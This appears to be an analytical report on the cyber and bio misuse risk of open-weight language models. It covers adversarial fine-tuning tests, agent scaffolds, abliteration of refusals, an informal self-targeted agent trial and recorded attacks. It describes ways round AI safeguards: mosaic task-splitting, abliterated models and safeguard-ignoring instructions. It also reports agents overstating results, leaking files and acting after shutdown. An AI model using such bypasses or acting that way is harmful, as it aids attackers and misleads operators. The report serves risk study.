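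From the fitted curve, the researchers estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. The estimate is rough. OpenAI's model card describes 16 attempts per challenge, and if the researchers fitted the curve to those, they extrapolated to more than twenty times the range of their data. The formula also assumes that gpt-oss would solve every challenge with enough attempts, which may be false for some.

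Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker could manage 367 attempts when searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer, where failures use only time and electricity. But against a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders.

### The combinations that the test left out

The experiments used basic scaffolds, in which a single agent worked through the task with a browser or a terminal. Wallace and colleagues list this among the reasons they may have underestimated the model. They cite earlier work that got better results with layered scaffolds, in which one agent keeps track of the whole task and hands parts of it to others. Other methods they list as untried include specialised security software, using a language model to pick the best of several attempts, and "ensembling with other LLMs", or having several models work on the same problem.

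The researchers also say their training data was small and covered the necessary skills unevenly. The cybersecurity data had many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software.

None of the experiments paired the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a closed model. The paper addresses this possibility indirectly, citing Jones and colleagues. In biology, it uses a helpful-only version of o3 as an upper limit on the help an attacker could get by jailbreaking a closed model or by splitting a harmful request into harmless pieces. The reasoning is that someone who gets o3's help in pieces will do no better than someone using a version that never refuses.

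That is a sensible way to estimate what o3 alone could contribute, but it has two weaknesses as an upper limit on what a combination of models could do. First, OpenAI already had a more capable closed model on the market, ChatGPT Agent, which it was treating as High in biology. An attacker splitting up tasks would presumably have sent the pieces to that model instead. Second, the estimate leaves out whatever the open-weight model adds. In later tests by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, GPT-5 was more useful to an attacker who paired it with a better open-weight model.

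An outside reviewer had suggested measuring something close to this. Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on its method, and it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. It declined a recommendation to calculate a combined score for open and closed models. From the model card's summary, the proposal seems to have been to use the closed model's answers where it gave them and test how well an open-weight model could answer the questions it refused.

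OpenAI replied that closed models already answered nearly all the test questions, because most of the questions were harmless stand-ins, so the combined score would have been almost the same as the closed model's own. This is true, and Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues designed their benchmark to avoid the same problem. But it means that OpenAI's tests could hardly have detected any gain from combining models, except on Gryphon Free Response, which closed models did refuse.

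OpenAI also decided against using a stronger scaffold, which picks the best of several attempts, in all its tests. It had tried one version in the cyber tests and expected little further improvement from the rest.

For METR's review, OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR considers that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of its most urgent points. Its main remaining concern is that OpenAI hasn't published the scores at which it would call a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but didn't share them.

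METR also mentions a possibility that the exercise excluded. A biology start-up with more money than the simulated attacker might heavily retrain gpt-oss for its own research and publish the result. Someone with a harmful purpose could then adapt that model without needing the start-up's resources.

In a later monitoring study by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b did far better on security exercises when it directed agents running on the closed model GPT-5.2 than when it worked alone. The scaffold also differed between the two setups, and the exercises weren't the ones OpenAI used. Still, OpenAI's researchers had traced most of gpt-oss's failures to poor handling of long tasks, and a stronger closed model can make up for that weakness. So the results of fine-tuning gpt-oss on more hacking puzzles may have been a poor guide to what an attacker with access to a closed model could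 do.

OpenAI concluded from its results that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological ability available from open-weight models, and it released the model. The ICLR 2026 version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the net new harm from the release as limited. The evidence supports this for the fine-tuned model working alone with simple tools, but it is much weaker for gpt-oss as part of a larger system.

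### Later tests of open releases

Few developers have published tests like this. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that gpt-oss was, to their knowledge, the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. The American company Thinking Machines also describes fine-tuning variants of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small for similar tests in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It hired outside testers too, including FAR.AI for weapons and cyber abilities, and reports that they found nothing that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models already allow.

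Unlike OpenAI, Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for programming. It assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. That is a weak reason, because such a user can download a model that an expert has already altered. Meta says it intends to include fine-tuning in future. Its report is dated May 2026, though the models it used for comparison date from 2025.

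In the cyber tests, Meta gave each model only a command line and Python, and it acknowledges that richer scaffolds might have revealed more ability. Each model had ten attempts at every challenge. Code World Model solved 25.0% of the Cybench challenges and gpt-oss-120b solved 27.5%. Meta concluded that Code World Model added little to the risk from existing models. That is plausible if better tools would help all of them by a similar amount, which Meta did not test.

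By August 2026, Meta was releasing models designed to act as agents. One of them, Muse Glimmer, has 30 billion parameters and runs on a good home computer. According to the copy of Meta's model card in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, it scored 74.6 on a web research test, while two rivals of similar size scored 61.7 and 71.1. On a test of using outside tools, it scored 75.5 and the same rivals scored 54.2 and 62.5.

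Muse Glimmer's biology results were less striking. It scored 37.0% on a test of virology troubleshooting, between its two rivals at 33.7% and 43.5% and below the far larger Kimi K3 at 48.0%. Meta used results like these to argue that the model was unlikely to enable new threats. It didn't report separate cyber tests, but inferred a moderate or lower risk because Muse Glimmer is generally weaker than another Meta model with that rating. The card doesn't mention a fine-tuned version or web search in the biology tests, though it refers readers to a longer report on that other model for the methods. Muse Glimmer stands out from its rivals in searching and using tools, so a biology test that gave all of them a browser would have been more informative.

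Developers still feature refusal rates prominently in new releases. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports in its summary that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. This rate measures how the model responds to people who run it unchanged.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. An attacker would therefore gain little on such tasks by removing the model's refusals. Any further gain would have to come from specialist training, better tools or other models.

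Tse and colleagues consider worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open-weight release. They want developers to allow for every change someone might make to the weights, including editing them, compressing them, merging them with another model's and training them on another model's answers. Someone can combine the model with a search engine or a closed model without changing its weights, so a developer could test for everything on that list and still not know how the model performs with either.

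## Cyber agents built on open models with refusals removed

OpenAI's researchers found that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it handled long tasks badly, but they tested it only in basic scaffolds. Several research groups have measured how much a better scaffold helps. Most used capture-the-flag challenges or penetration testing, in which someone breaks into a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses.

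To measure the effect of one part of a scaffold, such as its memory or a second agent, researchers have to change the scaffold while keeping the model the same.

### Tools, planning and memory

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a GPT-5.2 agent that could only type commands into a computer and react to the results, then added three parts one after another. They tested each version on 104 short web-security exercises, 13 practice machines and a simulated company network of five computers.

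| Scaffold | Web exercises solved | Practice machines taken over (of 13) | Network computers taken over (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Tools and reference material added | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Planning added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Memory added | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The web exercises usually take one to three steps, and an agent often fails them because it lacks the right program or gets a command wrong, so tools helped a lot. They did not help on the company network, where an attack needs five to ten steps in the right order.

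The planner estimates how promising each line of attack is and drops the ones that keep failing. Agents without a planner tend to settle on their first idea. On the practice machines, an earlier scaffold took about 12 steps down one path before changing course, while the new one took about 5. The memory keeps a record outside the model's context, the text the model can consider at one time. Agents without such a record sometimes lost passwords they had already found.

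Deng and colleagues also read 200 records of failed attempts by five older scaffolds. They attributed 42% of the failures to missing tools or knowledge and 58% to poor planning or lost information. On the company network, they attributed 79% to poor planning or lost information.

The size of each step in the table depends on the order in which the researchers added the parts. For example, memory might contribute less to a scaffold that doesn't plan. The numbers in the last two columns are also small, and the practice machines have published solutions that GPT-5.2 may have seen in training. However, the scaffold also did well on new machines without published solutions. Running on Claude Opus 4.1 in a live competition, it completed 10 of 13 and placed in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. It failed on the two hardest machines and one from the level below.

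The older scaffolds helped little. With GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, four of them solved between 50% and 61% of the web exercises, compared with 54% for the plain command line. Deng and colleagues explain that the scaffolds were built to make up for weaknesses of older models, such as a short context, that newer models no longer have.

They conclude, on thin evidence, that the choice between existing scaffolds matters less as models improve. The gap between the best and worst of the five older scaffolds was 12 percentage points with GPT-4o and 9 with GPT-5, but it was 11 in a later test of four of them with GPT-5.2. Their own scaffold was 24 points ahead of the best of those four.

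A scaffold can also limit a model's performance. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four scaffolds on 17 new challenges written for a university competition. The model solved 12 and 11 challenges in the two scaffolds that let it install programs and type commands freely. It solved 7 and 3 in the other two, which gave it a fixed set of tools or unfamiliar substitutes for ordinary commands.

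Removing individual tools reduces an agent's performance less if the model can still run commands some other way. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which testers removed some of the agents' usual tools. Performance fell only slightly. The agents found workarounds but used more tokens.

Reference material can matter more. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) describes an agent that looks up hacking knowledge in a prepared library. Without the library, it solved 14 fewer challenges in a set of about 100 written for school pupils. The library serves a similar purpose to web search, except that someone has already chosen the useful pages.

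### Sub-agents, retries and checks

*Incalmo* (2025) describes a scaffold in which one model decides the next step in general terms and specialised agents carry it out. Leading models using existing methods largely failed to attack networks of many computers on their own. With this scaffold, even small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded in most of the test networks, and a successful attack took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. The paper concludes that the scaffold matters more than the size of the model.

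Tang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same small model, Haiku 3.5. It solved between one and three of their 17 challenges in every scaffold, and they concluded that the model limits how well an agent can perform.

The difference probably comes from how much of the task each scaffold handles. The specialised agents in *Incalmo* were designed to carry out network attacks, and the researchers who built them also built the test networks. Tang and colleagues' challenges were new puzzles, which left more for the model to work out. If so, a weak model can do well on familiar kinds of attack once an expert has built the necessary knowledge into software, and someone without that expertise needs only a copy of the software.

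*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 36 challenges from the school competition, and it solved 58% of them in a single attempt. The researchers then tried five ways of improving this: more attempts, longer attempts, rewriting the task description after each failure, training the model on its own successes, and having it redesign its own workflow. With less than $36 of rented computing, the number of challenges solved rose by more than 40%, from about 21 to at least 29.

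Rewriting the task description after a failure worked best and required only one extra request per attempt. Agents that simply try again often repeat themselves. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) similarly reports that, on flaws in real software, agents that failed once nearly always failed again unless they received feedback on the first attempt.

The 40% figure applies to targets that an attacker can try as often as they like, such as a file on their own computer. Wei and colleagues contrast these with targets that change in response to failure, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. An attacker has to make most improvements to the agent before attacking such targets, and the gains from a small budget are lower.

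Wei and colleagues left out help from stronger models because they wanted to know what Qwen itself contributed. That makes sense for judging the risk of one model, but it also means their figures exclude web search and closed models, which a real attacker could add.

Some scaffolds use a second agent to check a planned action before the first agent carries it out. The system in *Co-RedTeam* (2026) performed clearly worse without this check. Removing an agent that criticised the system's ideas mainly made it worse at finding flaws.

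A person can do this checking too. Tang and colleagues asked the developers of their best agent to return to the five challenges it had failed with Sonnet 4.5. With a few human hints, the agent solved two. In one case, it had used up its whole budget trying to start a program that couldn't run on its computer. A person then told it to read the program's code instead.

Researchers measured most of these gains on closed models, because they usually test the strongest models available. An attacker can put an uncensored open-weight model into the same published scaffolds, but the model will gain as much only if it is good enough to use them.

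### How close open models come

In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of how well open-weight and closed models can hack. The first of its two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks. Someone with a general technical background could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight call for ten or more years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The second was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model attempted it ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

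AISI then looked for the closed model that performed most like each open-weight one and counted the months between their release dates.

| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results on short tasks | Closed model with similar results on the 32-step attack | Cost of a full attempt at the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | about $46 |
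| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels. On the long attack, it kept up until step 11 and then stalled.

AISI puts the lag at four to seven months. That range fits GLM-5.2 on both tests, but it is too short for DeepSeek V4-Pro on the long attack. Sonnet 4.5 got further in that attack, although it was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking, so DeepSeek's lag there must be more than seven months.

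AISI treats its results on long attacks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. If the problem was planning, a better scaffold might get GLM-5.2 past step 11, just as adding planning and memory helped GPT-5.2 get further on Deng and colleagues' network. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, and it thinks the results slightly underestimate them. The underestimate could be larger for long attacks, but a better scaffold would also help the closed models, so the gap between open and closed models might not change.

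The simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that completes 11 steps there might not complete them against a company that is watching for intruders.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, and an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for that price, although it got less far each time. On short tasks that both models in each comparison solved at every attempt, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so the actual costs may have been different.

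Measuring the gap in months can understate it. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February. But in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that two later closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly completed the 32-step attack. In June, an attacker with access to the best closed models could have combined an open model with a much stronger one than a four-month lag suggests.

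AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps. It planned to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 next. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack, which suggests that open-weight models have since made some of that progress, but it is hard to say how much without the same test.

### Whether removing refusals costs ability

AISI tested the models as their developers had released them, and refusals had little effect. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but answered after a few repeat attempts. An attacker who wants no refusals at all can use an uncensored copy, but it may be less capable than the original.

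Abliteration plausibly makes models less capable. It finds a pattern of activity inside the model that goes with refusing, and edits the weights to suppress it. If other reasoning also depends on that pattern, the edit will damage that reasoning too. *Возвращение еретика* ("The Return of the Heretic"), a 2026 article in the Russian hacking magazine Xakep, claims that early abliterated models were noticeably less intelligent than the originals. It also claims, without giving measurements, that small models are most affected, that models with 70 billion parameters or more are less affected, and that errors build up as a conversation gets longer.

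In OpenAI's test, by contrast, gpt-oss did about as well on graduate-level science questions after training had removed its refusals. But OpenAI used its own reinforcement learning, which is gentler and more expensive than the edits behind most uncensored models. Science questions are also a poor test of the damage Xakep describes, because each needs only a single answer.

Even a small loss of capability from removing refusals could matter in a long attack. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete a 32-step attack 72% of the time. If removing refusals lowers its success rate per step to 98%, it will complete the attack 52% of the time. That one-point difference would be hard to detect with a test of single questions. Real agents can often recover from mistakes, so the effect would be smaller for them.

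Removing refusals might also improve a model's results by turning soft refusals, like those Meta saw in gpt-oss-120b, into real attempts. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* reports that models bet more readily after refusals are removed, which could help or harm an agent that has to decide when to give up on a line of attack.

Running the original and several uncensored copies through the same long exercises in the same scaffold would settle this. Until someone does, results such as AISI's for an original model are only an estimate of what its uncensored copies can do. The question may hardly matter for GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks.

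### A hundred agents against one person's accounts

In September 2026 Shrivu Shankar, a programmer who writes a newsletter, had about 100 agents spend five hours trying to break into his own online accounts. He used three uncensored models from Hugging Face, made from GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. He ran them on rented computers and connected them to Codex CLI, OpenAI's software for running coding agents. Each agent had a web browser and could set up its own servers. Shankar kept his instructions simple, to imitate an unsophisticated attacker who knows little more than the target's name.

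The attack used no closed model. OpenAI contributed only the scaffold, and the agents sent their requests to the computers Shankar had rented, so OpenAI's account-level monitoring would have had no queries to check.

The agents got into five accounts. In three cases they found simple flaws in old side projects and demonstrations that Shankar had built. In the other two they guessed a password, once by working out a variation on one he had used elsewhere. They found no zero-days (flaws that a program's maker doesn't yet know about) in anyone else's software, and they did not get into his email, password manager or bank. They also made 16 attempts to trick him, with messages that he easily recognised as written by AI. Some of these messages arrived after he had shut down the computers, because the agents had scheduled them.

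Shankar changed the goal in some sessions so that finding sensitive personal information would also count as success. The agents found his phone number and home address by comparing several public sources, each of which was slightly wrong.

The experiment cost $210, or about $40 per account. Shankar thinks similar results could cost less than $5 per account within a year. He considers the agents far less capable than most human hackers but worries that they are cheap enough to use against every employee of a company.

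This was one informal trial with no control group. Shankar did not run the same agents on the original models, on a closed model or in a different scaffold, and he didn't ask a person to try the same thing with ordinary security software. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the result came from removing refusals, from the models or from Codex CLI. An automated scanner that uses no language model might well have compromised old side projects with simple flaws.

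He was also an unusual target. Most people have never put their own software on the internet, as he points out, so three of the five break-ins would not apply to them. The two guessed passwords are more worrying because many people reuse old passwords with small changes.

Shankar ran the attacks, was their target and judged the results. This could have biased what he counted, but it also let him check the agents' claims. They reported six software flaws, and he rejected three because they had no real effect or weren't convincing. He also knew whether the personal information was correct, which a real attacker would not know.

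The trial's setup probably made the agents look weaker than they could be. They had no money, so they couldn't buy a convincing web address for their fake messages. Shankar also didn't use specialised sub-agents or a planner that estimates difficulty, and he says more work on the instructions or the coordination could substantially improve the results.

The agents were also cautious at first, even with the models' refusals removed, and Shankar had to word the goal more forcefully. He adds that unmodified open-weight models need a lot of persuading to attack someone. AISI and SaferAI saw few or no refusals, but they used test exercises, which are less obviously harmful than a request to break into a named person's accounts. Refusal rates on exercises may therefore understate what an attacker gains from an uncensored copy.

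The trial shows only that one person, in one weekend and without a closed model, got agents to find and break into real accounts on the live internet. Before they could attack, the agents had to discover which websites belonged to him, a step that capture-the-flag challenges leave out.

### Where uncensored models come from

Shankar did not have to remove any refusals himself. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models (models with their refusals removed), compared with about 600 in 2024. Removing refusals used to require a specialist, but automated tools can now do it in minutes, and the head of one AI security company told the outlet that a $400 laptop is enough.

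In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that in July the platform had more than 6,500 models under several labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed. He reported in November that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained, and he questions how the platform applies its content policy. Nvidia, a much larger company, has bought Hugging Face and now faces the same question.

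These counts are hard to compare with each other or with the 3,471 original uncensored models that 10a Labs counted up to March 2026. A search by label includes repackaged copies of the same model and misses any model whose uploader didn't label it. The growth since 2024 is too large to come only from differences in counting, but the rise from 6,000 to 6,500 between May and July may only reflect the extra labels. None of the counts measures how many people use the models or what they use them for.

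*Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study, looked at what people use in practice by searching for computers running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models at home or in an office. Normally only the owner can reach the model, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, did the study with Censys, which scans the internet for exposed machines. Over 293 days they found 175,108 exposed computers running Ollama in 130 countries. Many appeared only briefly, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity.

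Strangers can use these computers without an account, and the owner pays for the electricity. Over 48% of them offered models that could call tools, so they could potentially do more than write text. But the most common models were versions of Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. These are far weaker than the models Shankar ran and would suit spam or fraudulent messages better than a long attack on a network.

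At least 201 of the computers, about 0.1% of the total, used a standard set of instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, the researchers could read the models' instructions in only about a quarter of cases and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm, which is just under 2% of everything they found. The count of 201 would also miss a computer running an abliterated model, which needs no such instructions because its weights have been edited.

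The study doesn't measure how many attackers use open-weight models. Censys could only find copies that were open to the internet. Most of the owners had probably misconfigured them, and a careful attacker would use a private copy.

People who don't want to run a model themselves can now pay a company to run it for them. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers altered versions of GLM-5.3 and other open-weight models through a web page or an API. One of its founders says defenders need such models to imitate attackers. SC Media reports that the company lets customers add their own filters but has not yet introduced robust identity checks. Shankar estimates that such a shared service would have cut his costs to about a fifth of what he paid.

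A hosted service also restores some of the control that developers give up when they release a model's weights. Shankar proposes that governments regulate these services, much as they require crypto exchanges to check their customers' identities, and leave the weights unregulated. Such a rule would cover people who rent access to an uncensored model, but it would not have covered Shankar, who rented bare computers and loaded the models himself.

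## Recorded attacks that used open models, closed models and agent software

Shankar attacked only his own accounts, but criminals and spies have also put language models inside agent software. Reports on these attacks, published by several companies, help establish which combinations of models people use against real victims, though each investigator sees only part of an attack. The provider of a closed model has the requests sent to its own model, and a security company usually has whatever files the attacker left behind.

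In three of the four attacks that investigators have described in most detail, the attacker left working files on a publicly accessible server. A careful attacker who ran an open-weight model on private computers would leave no exposed files and no records with a model company, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless attackers and users of closed models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a similar point about Anthropic's data, noting that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid the company's monitoring.

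The published cases are also more dramatic than most misuse. Mishcon de Reya cites Anthropic figures showing that 67.3% of 832 accounts had used AI to write malicious software, but only 6.5% had used it to help them move through a network after breaking in. Companies with a commercial interest choose which cases to publish. Palo Alto Networks, Acronis and Amazon sell security products, and Anthropic sells a model that it recommends to defenders.

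### A closed model given pieces of a spying operation

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the attackers, whom the company calls GTG-1002, used Claude through its ordinary service. They ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to security tools that were mostly open source.

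The attackers also built a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers pretended to be security professionals doing defensive tests. The framework recorded progress, so the work could continue over several days. This is a real example of a mosaic prompt, which Glukhov and colleagues described in 2023, where only the attacker knows how the harmless-looking pieces fit together.

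People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to breaking in, using stolen passwords, and deciding which data to take. In one example sequence from Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the "tactical" work. The company inferred this from the pace and volume of requests, which at times reached several per second, but it doesn't explain what it counted as a unit of work. If it counted something like requests, an agent would reach a high percentage by making thousands of trivial checks. The figure is good evidence that the attackers automated most of the routine work, but weak evidence that Claude replaced 80% to 90% of a skilled team.

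The investigation confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated its results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything it claimed to have found.

SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) notes that the company attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". Anthropic hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't assess the attribution. The company also suggests that attackers probably use other leading models in the same way, but this is a guess because it can see only how Claude is used. For the same reason, it couldn't know whether the attackers had used an open-weight model for anything Claude refused, and nothing in its account suggests that they did.

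The volume of activity eventually exposed the attackers, and Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. It could reconstruct so much of the operation because every part of it had passed through Anthropic's service.

### Two commercial models and 600 firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon's security researchers found the attacker's plans, code and victim data on a public server. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) confirms that the attacker used at least two commercial language-model services. One wrote most of the tools and plans, and the attacker used the other for extra advice when stuck inside a particular network.

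AWS doesn't name the models, but CyberInsider, reporting on a separate investigation by the security company Hunt.io, identifies them as DeepSeek and Claude. A custom server passed the attacker's findings to them and returned attack plans. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, but CyberInsider describes both models as commercial, and neither account suggests that the attacker ran a private copy or removed any refusals. AWS doesn't mention either service refusing a request, even when the attacker submitted the layout of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked how to get further. The attacker seems to have used the second model for a second opinion, not to get around the first one's safeguards.

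The attacker had much less automation than GTG-1002 and seems to have carried out most of the intrusions personally, using scripts and plans from the models. The attacker got in by trying common passwords on login pages that didn't require a second proof of identity. AWS did not observe the attacker exploiting flaws in the firewalls' software.

AWS believes that AI let one person, or a very small group, work on a scale that would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. It inferred this from the amount of code on the server, much of which it judged to be AI-written from features such as comments that merely repeat function names. The models probably helped more with later steps, such as sorting the stolen settings and planning how to reach other computers, than with trying common passwords on many devices, which doesn't require a language model.

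The evidence of the attacker's limits is stronger because it comes from their own notes, which record repeated failures against updated systems and closed connections. The attacker couldn't adapt the models' plans when conditions differed, and generally moved on to easier victims. AWS recommends some of its own products in its account, but its main advice is to use better passwords and a second login check.

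### An open-source agent that failed without help

In May 2026, a Chinese-speaking attacker gave an agent one task and left it to work on its own. The agent ran in Hermes Agent, open-source software from Nous Research. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, recovered the session log.

The attacker used DeepSeek's model through the company's own service, so the company could in principle have logged or refused the requests, even though it is known for open-weight models. The scaffold gave the model a command line, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and instructions for using them. The attacker communicated with it through the messaging app Telegram.

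The agent downloaded published attack code for a known flaw in one program and found 84 servers that seemed to run the program. It identified one with a vulnerable version, but the attack also needed a setting that the server didn't have. The agent then gave up on the program, compared ten other families of software, and picked one with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these, checked around 40, and found three with a vulnerable version. These attempts failed too, because the servers required a login. It tried more than 50 others without success before the log ends.

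Deng and colleagues found that agents without a planner tend to stick with their first idea. This agent did change course, but it chose its second target before finding that the attack needed a publicly accessible page. A person who had read the attack code carefully could have ruled out many of the servers earlier.

The same attacker did better by hand, using ordinary scripts and direct attacks to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems. This isn't a fair comparison between the person and the agent, because the two attacked different software with different flaws. Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across both kinds of attack.

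Unit 42 says that the agent did "hundreds of hours" of targeting work in minutes, but gives no basis for the comparison. A short script could check which version about 40 servers are running. Unit 42 also says that the agent narrowly failed, because servers with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. They would have been, but the agent didn't find any. Unit 42's account begins and ends with advertisements for Palo Alto Networks' products.

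The attacker had also set up several other models. Unit 42 found only connection tests in the Claude Code records. The attacker had given OpenAI's Codex access to folders of attack code, but no conversations survived. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 infers that the attacker settled on DeepSeek because it was the most permissive model available. The refusals are consistent with that explanation, but the attacker may also have chosen DeepSeek because of its cost or because they already used it to sort news about software flaws.

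Unit 42 learned all this from files the agent exposed by mistake. When the attacker asked it over Telegram to start a file server, the agent shared the attacker's whole home folder with the internet, including passwords for AI services, lists of targets and the agent's own logs.

### Twelve agents and a change of model

In November 2026, the security company Acronis described in *BOSSAI* how one person in Taiwan had targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The operator used a system of 12 agents, which they called BOSSAI. Some agents built and maintained the system, and others scanned or attacked websites, partly with open-source penetration-testing software.

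Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) adds that the operator gave the agents tasks through messaging apps. Several tools could run without approval, and written instructions carried methods and details about targets from one campaign to the next. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that the agents didn't communicate with each other, although Acronis calls them a mesh. The operator coordinated their work, as a planner or lead agent does in some of the scaffolds described earlier.

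The operator used commercial models to build the system. According to Acronis, these models repeatedly refused to look for weaknesses in a target or exploit them, and several asked for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open-source models also refused and warned the operator about computer crime laws. The operator then switched to abliterated models on computers they controlled, which included rented graphics processors, according to Cybernews.

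The replacements were less capable, and the operator didn't have much computing power to run them. They produced a lot of output with many mistakes, which made the operator's work harder. The operator had also told the agents not to interrupt, so nobody corrected them when they dismissed promising targets, including a Honduran military base, as out of scope.

Even so, some attacks succeeded. Cybernews lists heart readings and ambulance video from a patient-care system run by Taipei's fire department, case records from the city's emergency dispatch system, and about 206,800 residential phone records from Mexico. In Thailand, the agents identified 489 targets at 45 universities and took data from three of them.

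Acronis had unusually direct evidence of the refusals and the change of models, drawn from more than 90,000 files and about nine gigabytes of logs, chat histories and tools on a badly configured server. The operator's motive is much less certain, since Acronis writes that they presumably wanted money but also calls the attacks espionage. Acronis also considers the operation a sign that one person can now do what once took a team. Several confirmed thefts by one person are serious, but the hundreds of targets are weaker evidence for that claim, since automated scanners could reach that many long before language models.

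### Whether anyone has combined an uncensored model with a closed one

Jones and colleagues described in 2024 how a model with safeguards can do the acceptable work while an uncensored model does what the first refuses. The Taiwanese operation is the clearest recorded case of this combination. Acronis distinguishes the commercial models from the Chinese open-source ones, which suggests that at least some of the commercial models were closed.

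The operator doesn't seem to have planned the combination, but turned to the abliterated models because the others refused. It's also unclear whether the commercial models did the hardest part. In the 2024 experiments, the strong model supplied skill that the weak one lacked. In this case, the commercial models built infrastructure, which the operator might have managed with downloaded software or the abliterated models alone. Nobody can rerun the operation without the commercial models to check. The case is good evidence that attackers combine models in this way, but it doesn't show how much they gain.

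The table compares it with the other operations, including one against Taiwan's government that is described below.

| Account | Closed models | Open-weight models | Uncensored model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude, for most of the attack | None known | No evidence |
| AWS and CyberInsider, early 2026 | Claude, for plans and code | DeepSeek, apparently through a service | No evidence |
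| Unit 42, May 2026 | Claude and GPT-5.4, with little confirmed use | DeepSeek, through its developer's service | No evidence |
| Attack on Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not |
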